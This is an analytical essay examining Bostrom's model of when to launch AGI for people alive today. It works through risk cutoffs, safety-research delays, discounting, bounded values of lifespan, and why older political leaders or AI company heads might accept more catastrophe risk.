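People could delay the launch instead of choosing between now and never. Safety research may reduce the risk while they wait, although some of them will die before the launch. Bostrom therefore also asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today.

Suppose that the risk p falls at a continuous rate r. Waiting a little longer reduces the chance of catastrophe at a rate of r × p. It also means that people die at a rate of m0, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The two effects balance when p = m0/(m0 + r). The years people enjoy while waiting count slightly in favour of delay, so the exact rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

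p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and the same person who would prefer a 97% risk to never having AGI should wait until the risk is down to 19%. They should wait until it reaches 3.4% if it halves every year, but only until it reaches 69% if it falls by 1% a year. The option to wait can thus greatly reduce the acceptable risk even for someone who is not risk-averse.

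The next table starts with this model and adds Bostrom's other considerations one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year. He discounts future years by 3%, assumes life after AGI is twice as good, and then makes each extra year of life worth less than the one before.

| | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
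| With 3% discounting | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And extra years worth less | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the extra years lie far in the future, so they lose more of their value than the years people would risk by launching now. If life is better after AGI, people lose more by waiting. Valuing extra years less adds a year or two to most of these delays. With all three adjustments, people who face an initial risk of 50% or more should launch once it falls to about 21%.

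Very long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. If the initial risk is 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait in the first model is 31 years. (Bostrom's table lists 14.3, a misprint that a reader spotted.) If safety research makes no progress, there is no reason to wait, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching.

If waiting makes success more likely, people should wait even for a life after AGI that is infinitely better than life today. They should launch only once the risk has fallen to (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. With safety progress of 10% a year, this threshold is 19% without discounting and 34% at a discount rate of 3%. In this case, impatience raises the acceptable risk because people want the better life to start sooner.

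Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is available now and the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best delay is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause just before full deployment. This advice depends on safety research progressing as quickly as assumed during the pause, and on developers being able to stop, which rivals may make difficult.

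### How quickly extra years lose value

Bostrom applies the CRRA family to the length of life, so that each extra year adds less value than the one before. The value of T years is proportional to T^(1−κ), where κ is the curvature over length of life, as distinct from γ, the curvature over consumption. Estimates of the exponent from health economics range from about 0.65 to 0.85. Bostrom's main value is 0.74, so κ is 0.26.

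This curvature is mild. For a life of 1,400 years instead of 40, it lowers the cutoff from 97% to 93%, and even a κ of 0.35, Bostrom's highest value, lowers it only to 90%. The value of a longer life also has no ceiling, because T^0.74 grows without limit, so a million years of life would justify a risk of more than 99.9%. Bostrom has not tested substantial risk aversion, although he concludes that even this does not radically change his results.

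Raising κ can't supply the missing ceiling, because at 1 or above the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no number of years would justify any risk. Bernoulli had the same difficulty with starvation. We need a different kind of curve, such as 1 − exp(−T/40), which puts immediate death at zero and never rises above 1. On this curve, the next 28 years are worth half as much as living forever. The table compares several curves for someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years.

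| Value of T more years | Cutoff for 80 years | For 1,400 years | For endless life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to T (κ = 0) | 50% | 97% | anything below 100% |
| κ = 0.26 | 40% | 93% | anything below 100% |
| κ = 0.5 | 29% | 83% | anything below 100% |
| 1 − exp(−T/40) | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 − exp(−T/20) | 12% | 14% | 14% |

Someone with κ = 0.5 and someone with the first of the two bounded curves would take nearly the same risk to double their remaining life. But for 1,400 years, the person with κ = 0.5 would accept a risk of 83% and the other only 37%. We may therefore learn very little about the value of extreme lifespans from evidence about ordinary ones, just as we may learn little about the value of a million-fold gain in income from evidence about ordinary incomes.

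Bostrom checks his results with a bounded curve of this type, but it levels off so gradually that its ceiling hardly matters. He sets its curvature to match κ = 0.26 at the value of a successful launch, about 65 years of present-quality life after discounting. At that value, the curve reaches only 23% of its ceiling. With no safety progress, using this curve lowers the cutoff from 72% to 69%.

Discounting has a much larger effect, because it puts a ceiling on the value of a long life. At 3% a year, endless life is worth only 1/0.03, or about 33 years of life now. The cutoff for launching now or never becomes

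1 − (m1 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ),

which is 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or 44%. This is why Bostrom's table for 3% discounting recommends never launching at a risk of 50% if safety research makes no progress. Abolishing death altogether would raise the cutoff only to 45%.

Discounting is mathematically the same as using the bounded curves. Adding up T years discounted at 1/40, or 2.5%, a year and rescaling the total gives the curve 1 − exp(−T/40). At that discount rate, Bostrom's formula gives 49% rather than 37% only because it uses a constant risk of death instead of exactly 40 more years. With a constant risk, some people die soon, and they have the most to gain.

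A ceiling matters less if people can wait. With safety progress of 10% a year, discounting at 3% lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19% to 15%, and discounting at 5% lowers it to 13%. Bostrom is therefore right that his advice on timing is fairly robust when research steadily reduces the risk, but his advice on whether to launch at all is not.

Better lives also raise the acceptable risk by less if there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, even unlimited consumption makes a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now. Using that figure instead of assuming that life becomes twice as good lowers the cutoff with 3% discounting from 72% to 52%. But better health could improve life in ways that consumption cannot.

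### Whether seventy years are enough

Some people hold the "full cup" view Bostrom describes, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to enjoy 37 of the 40 years before they turn 70. Successful AGI could then add at most three years that count, so they should accept a risk of no more than 3/40, or 7.5%, for longer life alone. If AGI also made each of the 40 years one-sixth better, the cutoff would be 21%, and if it made them twice as good, 54%. Bostrom points out that better lives would still be a reason to want AGI even if longer ones were not.

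His main reply is that people who hold the full cup view confuse age with the conditions that usually come with it. Old people today often face illness, pain, loneliness and loss of independence, so it is not surprising if more years under those conditions seem unappealing. Someone restored to health and living among friends who also expected to live for centuries might very much welcome the same years.

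He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. Patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give it up.

This is good evidence against the view that extra years stop adding value at 70, since many people value life highly well past that age, even in poor health. It does not show that anyone would value their 500th year as much as their 50th, and a limit at 200 or 300 years would also fit the study. But even a limit that high would leave a lot to gain. If people valued every year equally up to 200 more years and then not at all, someone with 40 years left would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 80%.

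### If success does not bring rejuvenation

All these cutoffs assume that a safe AGI reliably delivers longer lives. It might not, because ageing could be harder to treat than Bostrom expects, or governments could restrict the treatments. If a safe launch brought 1,400 years of life only one time in ten, and otherwise changed nothing, life expectancy after the launch would be 176 years. The cutoff would still be 77% if all years counted equally, but it would be 7% with 3% discounting.

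Delay lowers the acceptable risk for the same reason. If treatments took 20 years to arrive, the undiscounted cutoff would fall only from 97% to 95%, but the discounted one would fall from 44% to 21%. Many people would die before the treatments became available, and the survivors' extra years would come later.

One reader of the forum post asks what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires could get the treatment. The world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, so the risk of extinction would have to be below about one in 80,000 to keep the average from falling. This is an extreme case, and medicines usually become cheaper over time. Still, a population-wide average may not show who gains the years and who only bears the risk.

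Longer lives might also come without AGI. Bostrom considers medicine that, before AGI is launched, reduces the death rate to 1/1,400 a year. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 50%, such medicine raises the best delay from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%. But another forum reader complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is, even though he admits that it could push the launch back considerably.

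Bostrom replies that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to make any pause as late as possible. The reader's complaint still seems fair, because the chance of another route to longer life matters even before anyone finds one. If people had a 20% chance of getting the same treatments without AGI, the cutoff with 3% discounting would fall from 44% to 35%.

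### Extinction as more than many deaths

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that AGI kills. A forum reader objects that, under this reading, Bostrom's simple model makes it acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but the reader argues that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because in the first case the surviving 3% could rebuild.

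Bostrom answers that his fuller models include considerations that the simple one ignores. He adds that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that such killing would leave people with extremely unequal lives. These are reasonable replies to the comparison, but they do not explain why extinction should count as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom leaves that question for future work.

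As with consumption, we can count extinction as worse than the individual deaths by an amount K, now measured in years of life per person. When K is 1,400, so that humanity's survival matters as much as everyone's extra-long life, the cutoff falls from 97% to 1,360/2,800, or 49%. When K is ten times larger, the cutoff falls to 9%. The same adjustment applies if failure could be worse than death for people alive today. Some forum readers worry that it could be, because the powerful might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

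Concern for future generations also makes waiting more attractive. A forum reader recalculated Bostrom's first timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to benefit them. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the optimal delay rises from eight months to 11 years. This lowers life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Even fairly modest concern for people who do not exist yet justifies a much longer delay, as long as waiting does make AGI safer.

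Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complex view and that it helps to study the parts separately. He also argues that governments seem to act more to benefit their current citizens than out of equal concern for everyone who might ever live. A critic replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic seems right, since even a K of a few thousand years per person, tiny compared with the number of people who could ever live, makes a large difference.

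### What people would actually choose

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds Bostrom's argument reckless. He thinks the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while still encouraging others to hurry. He also objects that the paper mostly measures people's well-being rather than what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

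This is a guess rather than a survey result. Even if he is right, a ceiling on the value of life would have to be extremely low to explain such an answer. On a bounded curve like those in the table, someone with 40 years left would reject a 1% risk only if the next six years were worth at least half as much to them as living forever. Hardly anyone values life that way. People who refused would more plausibly be doubting the offer or worrying about their children and humanity.

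Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because people who want a slower launch for their children's sake may want a faster one for their parents'. This is plausible for relatives who are alive today, but as Haggstrom points out, it doesn't address concern for later generations.

He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without people's informed consent. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. In reply to a similar objection on the forum, Bostrom says that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can help them make it. He expects the actual decision about AGI to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and he wants to know how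 people might improve it at the margin. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, because most of the people at risk will have no say in the decision.

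## Why an old leader may accept more risk than the public

Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years is an average over everyone alive, but only a few people could launch AGI or stop it, and some of them are old. Suppose a safe launch would give each of two people a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Without it, one can expect to live 40 more years and the other ten. If both discount future years at 3%, the person with 40 years left should accept a catastrophe risk of up to 44% to launch now rather than never, and the person with ten years left should accept up to 76%. Without discounting, the cutoffs are 97% and 99%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40 or ten.

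An older person also loses more from delay, because they are more likely to die before it ends. At a constant death rate, someone expected to live another 40 years has a 12% chance of dying during a five-year delay, while someone expected to live another ten has a 39% chance.

But an adult's death rate doubles roughly every eight years, so most of the younger person's risk lies decades away. The table compares constant and rising death rates, keeping life expectancies at 40 and ten years. The best delays assume a risk of catastrophe that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

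| | 40 years left | Ten years left |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for launching now or never, constant death rate | 44% | 76% |
| The same, rising death rate | 31% | 75% |
| Chance of dying during a five-year delay, constant death rate | 12% | 39% |
| The same, rising death rate | 1% | 26% |
| Best delay, constant death rate | 11 years | Under 2 years |
| The same, rising death rate | 20 years | 4 years |

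Death rates that rise with age widen the gap between the cutoffs, mostly by making the younger person more cautious. The younger person is more cautious because they can wait two decades with fairly little risk of dying.

Vladimir Putin is 74 (McHardy, 2026, *Putin, 74, Gets Bizarre Monkey Boost in Quest to Cheat Death*), Xi Jinping is 73 and Donald Trump is 80. The heads of the leading AI companies are much younger. Sam Altman of OpenAI is 41 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is 50. The next table uses approximate life expectancies for American men of similar ages, with death rates that rise with age and a 3% discount rate.

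| Age | Years left | Cutoff for launching now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 79% | None |
| 74 | 12 | 71% | 1 year |
| 50 | 29 | 43% | 11 years |
| 41 | 37 | 34% | 15 years |

Leaders probably live longer than these averages because they have excellent medical care, so their cutoffs should be somewhat lower. Still, the argument from age applies much better to heads of state than to the people who run AI companies. A 41-year-old has about as many years left as the average person alive, and so has no special reason to hurry because of age.

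The discount rate matters as much as age. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, although the estimates vary enormously. People that impatient would put little value on centuries of extra life, however old they are. Assuming constant death rates, their cutoffs would be only 7% for someone with 40 years left and 23% for someone with ten.

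### What wealth and power change

Leaders also have more to lose than most people. On Jones's curve with γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American, but 699 years of their own consumption to someone who consumes a hundred times as much.

This matters a great deal if the prize is only consumption, but much less if it is a longer life, because the value of a year of life then multiplies both the gain and the loss. The table shows the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2, with rising death rates and 3% discounting in the last two rows.

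| What success brings | Average consumption today | A hundred times the average |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited consumption only | 14% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited consumption and 1,400 years, for someone with 40 years left | 41% | 31% |
| The same, for someone with ten years left | 78% | 75% |

A rich old leader should therefore accept far less risk than the public for AGI that only makes people richer, but far more for AGI that lets people live for centuries.

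This can reverse if successful AGI would end the leader's rule. Suppose a leader with ten years left expects to rule until death, and values a year in power twice as much as an ordinary year. If AGI would bring them a long life but remove them from power, the highest catastrophe risk they should accept falls from 75% to 50%. If a year in power is worth four times as much as an ordinary year, they should accept essentially no risk. A leader with 40 years left should refuse the risk if a year in power is worth only about one and a half ordinary years.

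But if AGI would let the leader keep power as well as live longer, the cutoff goes back to 75%. It rises further if they expect to lose power soon without AGI. The most dangerous leader is therefore an old ruler who controls the technology, or expects to, and sees it as a way to rule for centuries. A democratic leader near the end of a final term has less power to preserve, though a wish for a longer life could still affect their decisions in office.

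### Who else gains from an early launch

Some members of the public also have reasons to prefer an early launch. Bostrom expects the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable to want one sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that although poor countries have younger populations, their lives are short enough that people there can still expect fewer remaining years, on average, than people in rich countries.

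For this reason, Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch AGI earlier. One might object that old people have already had their share of life. He replies with the case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that lets them live to 50. If there is only one dose, the 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. This is convincing for patients like these, but they would have equally short lives without the treatment, so the case does not settle whether an 80-year-old ruler has as strong a claim to more years as a 30-year-old.

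Bostrom also considers the opposite danger, that leaders keep postponing the launch indefinitely. Leaders with decades left to live may choose to wait, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same reason to wait may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single company, government or international body controlled the timing.

The disagreement between a leader and the public is largest when the public includes future generations. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares the one-time risk of a launch with the background danger of waiting. If success removes a yearly hazard h, and safety research reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

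h / (h + r).

For humanity, h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If h is 0.1% and safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until that risk falls to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war should launch once the risk falls to about 9%. For a person who cares only about their own survival, h is their yearly chance of dying. If that chance stays constant, the threshold is 19% for someone with 40 years left, as in Bostrom's model, and 49% for someone with ten.

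Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire, because selfish actors should accept more risk than humanity should. The technique might lower the risk enough for a selfish actor to launch, but not enough for humanity to want a launch. This warning seems right only if the actor would otherwise have waited much longer. In the model, a government with a threshold of 9% launches as soon as the risk falls to 9%, so if a technique cuts the risk to 5% before then, the government launches at 5% instead of 9%.

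### When your own death and everyone's are the same

*The Paradox of Doom* explains how this difference arises. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from individual causes, and M the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. A purely selfish person with no other reason for impatience multiplies the value of next year's utility by

(1 − M) × (1 − m).

The risk that everyone dies and the risk that only this person dies enter the formula in the same way, because the person dies in either case. Bostrom's surgery analogy therefore works well for someone like this, who should treat a 15% chance that everyone dies like a 15% chance of dying in surgery.

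People who care about their descendants discount the future less. If a family's birth rate is b and its head gives every member equal weight, the multiplier becomes (1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b). When births exactly replace deaths, this is just 1 − M, because children make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. With m at 2.5% and M at 0.1%, a selfish person discounts the future by 2.6% a year, and the head of the family by only 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" case, in which a child counts only about half because it carries half of a parent's genes, and the discount is about 1.4%.

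Paradoxically, a higher extinction risk makes all of them more impatient. If M rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, a benefit 20 years away loses about a fifth of its value, even for the head of a family who has no other reason to discount the future. People then have less reason to invest in anything that takes a long time to bring benefits, including work to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

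They allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the extinction risk. This exception seems large enough to remove much of the paradox for selfish people. Someone with 40 years left gains more than six years of life expectancy if the yearly extinction risk falls from 2% to 1%, but only 1.4 years if it falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. Halving a large risk is therefore worth more to a selfish person than halving a small one, as long as it happens soon.

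Other extinction risks can raise or lower the risk worth taking for AGI. Suppose humanity faces an additional 1% yearly chance of extinction from war or pandemics. With constant death rates and 3% discounting, the cutoff for someone with 40 years left rises from 44% to 53% if a safe AGI would end this danger, and falls to 37% if it would not. Fear of nuclear war therefore gives a leader a reason to hurry only if they expect AGI to protect them from it.

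### Do old leaders take more risks?

If having few years left made leaders reckless, old leaders might start more wars. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) tested this with more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, states with older leaders were more likely to start and escalate military disputes. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a similar finding in *Why Leaders Fight*, a book based on more than 2,400 leaders from almost the same period. Horowitz and Stam also co-wrote the book, so it is not a fully independent check.

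However, Horowitz and colleagues found the reverse in personalist regimes, where one person holds most of the power. Compared with other regimes, the risk of conflict fell as the leader got older. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, since a ruler with few constraints should be the freest to act on a short life expectancy.

Other evidence suggests the opposite for leaders in general. In an interview with IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, a researcher says that the younger leaders in their sample were twice as likely as the older ones to enter an international conflict. The researcher adds that the circumstances that bring someone to power may explain what looks like an effect of age. For example, a country may choose a much younger leader at the end of a war.

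Even a clear result from this research would tell us little about AGI, because it would show whether old leaders are generally more aggressive, not whether they would risk everyone's life to extend their own. Leaders who start wars rarely expect to die in them, and winning a war would not cure their ageing.

There is better evidence that some old leaders want to live much longer. *普丁想活到150歲* (沈, 2026) reports that a live broadcast picked up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150 at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. According to *Tako dolgo si želi živeti Vladimir Putin*, Putin told an AI conference that people could probably live to 150 but that even this would be too little, just as there is never enough money. Someone who means this does not think the value of living longer levels off at 70, or even at 150.

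Russia also has a national programme for life-extending technology, with a budget of two trillion roubles, which includes work on a gene therapy to slow the ageing of cells, according to Hougaard's *Vilde meldinger* (2026). An expert quoted there thinks the programme also reflects Putin's wish to stay president for as long as possible. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that an institute run by a close friend of Putin has helped create a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates.

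None of this shows that either leader would accept a catastrophe risk to live longer. A ruler can pursue gene therapy and primate blood without risking human extinction. If these treatments worked, he would have less reason to gamble on AGI.

### What drives the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies know about the danger. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) notes that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk at 10 to 25%. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. Amodei has also written an essay on the benefits AI could bring, which Bostrom cites when he discusses cures for disease and ageing.

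If the choice is between now and never, a selfish 41-year-old should accept a risk of up to 34%, so a risk of 10 to 25% would be acceptable. But if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the same person should prefer to wait about ten years when the risk starts at 10%, and about 15 years when it starts at 25%. A wish for longer life alone therefore may not explain why these companies press on, because someone who wanted only to live as long as possible, and who could set the pace for everyone, would slow down.

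But if they also expect life after AGI to be twice as good, they should launch at once if the risk is 10% and wait about six years if it is 25%. Better health might improve life that much, but more consumption would add little for someone who is already very rich.

Häggström suggests other reasons for the hurry. Company leaders may think that someone else will build AGI if they don't, or that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first. Some companies may also have a culture of overconfidence, and all of them face commercial pressure. He admits that guessing at other people's psychology is difficult and can be unfair. Still, these reasons explain the companies' behaviour better than fear of ageing does, because they also apply to people in their forties, who have time to wait.

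People's stated cutoffs are also much lower than these calculations imply. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson is in his forties, so a purely selfish calculation would give him a cutoff of over 30%. One person's answer proves little about company leaders, but it shows that a thoughtful judgement can differ greatly from a calculation based only on years of life.

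Häggström adds that such a limit should not apply separately to each new AI model. If every release carried a 2% risk of human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

### Children, legacy and treatments that come too late

Old leaders may care about people who will outlive them. Suppose a leader with ten years left to live has two children with 40 years left each, and values each child's life half as much as the leader's own. If AGI would give each of the three 1,400 years, the leader's cutoff falls from 75% to 53%. It doesn't fall further because the children would also benefit from a successful launch.

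Concern for relatives may roughly cancel out across the population, as Bostrom argues, but not for an old leader. The leader's parents have usually died, so most of the relatives the leader cares about are younger and would prefer to wait.

Concern for humanity, a nation or one's own reputation can have a larger effect, because extinction would destroy all three. The cutoff falls to 37% if humanity's survival matters to the leader as much as their own 1,400-year life, and to 7% if it matters ten times as much. But a wish for lasting fame can also encourage haste, and Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the reasons someone might want to speed up AGI.

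Accountability may restrain old leaders less than young ones. *Old and Young Politicians* (Alesina, Troiano and Cassidy, 2015) found that younger politicians in Italian local governments increased spending more before elections and obtained more money from higher levels of government. The paper interprets this as a sign that younger politicians care more about their future careers. Raising spending before an election shows responsiveness to voters, even when it is poor policy. If voters want caution about AGI, a leader with no further career to protect has less reason to do what they want.

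Doubt that treatments would arrive in time may restrain a selfish old leader more than anything else. The next table assumes that a safe launch leads to treatments only after a delay, during which death rates keep rising as usual.

| When treatments arrive after a safe launch | Cutoff with 40 years left | Cutoff with ten years left |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 31% | 75% |
| After 10 years | 30% | 54% |
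| After 20 years | 28% | 13% |

The delay hardly affects the younger person, who will probably live to see the treatments. The older person has only about a 7% chance of surviving 20 years, so they should accept less than half as much risk as the younger one. An old leader's willingness to take the risk therefore depends on believing that superintelligence would produce a cure for ageing within a few years. Powerful people might also get experimental treatments long before everyone else, which would make them more willing than others their age.

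### Longevity research as a way to reduce haste

Better medicine could make people more patient if they would otherwise rush AGI because they expect to die soon. Bostrom points out that expecting better medicine is enough to lengthen the best delay. In his example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, when it could be much safer, because their risk of dying during the wait would be about what they now face in less than ten years.

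Modest medical progress would also reduce the risk an old leader would accept. If medicine gave a leader 20 remaining years instead of ten, the highest catastrophe risk they would accept in a now-or-never choice to launch AGI would fall from 75% to 56%. If people stopped dying altogether and life after AGI were no better than before, they would have no reason to accept any risk.

They might still want AGI if it improved their lives in other ways. Suppose life after AGI is twice as good, future years are discounted at 3%, and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. With constant death rates, someone with 40 years left should launch once the risk falls to 25%, and someone with ten years left should launch at 49%. If nobody died, both should wait until the risk falls to 11%, so they would no longer disagree.

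Some people worried about AI have proposed funding longevity research to make AI developers more cautious. They argue that a developer who expects to die anyway has little to lose from a catastrophe, whereas one who could live for centuries without AGI has a lot to lose. The plan could help even if appeals to the interests of future generations fail, because it does not require anyone to care about them.

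Funding longevity research so that AI developers feel less need to hurry has several weaknesses, some of which its supporters acknowledge. If AGI arrives within ten years, the research will probably be too slow to help. Longer careers could benefit AI development more than safety research, since more people work on development. Success against ageing might also make developers eager to use AI to go further. A more basic problem is that nobody has shown that developers hurry because they fear death, so it would make sense to ask them before spending billions on that assumption.

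Longer life could also keep dangerous rulers in power. A dictator who expected to live to 150 might be less willing to gamble on AGI, but would have another 75 years to do other harm. The medical case for longevity research is strong, because it could save many lives whether or not anyone builds AGI. Its value as a way to slow the AGI race is more speculative, and it would not reduce the pressure that rivals put on each other.
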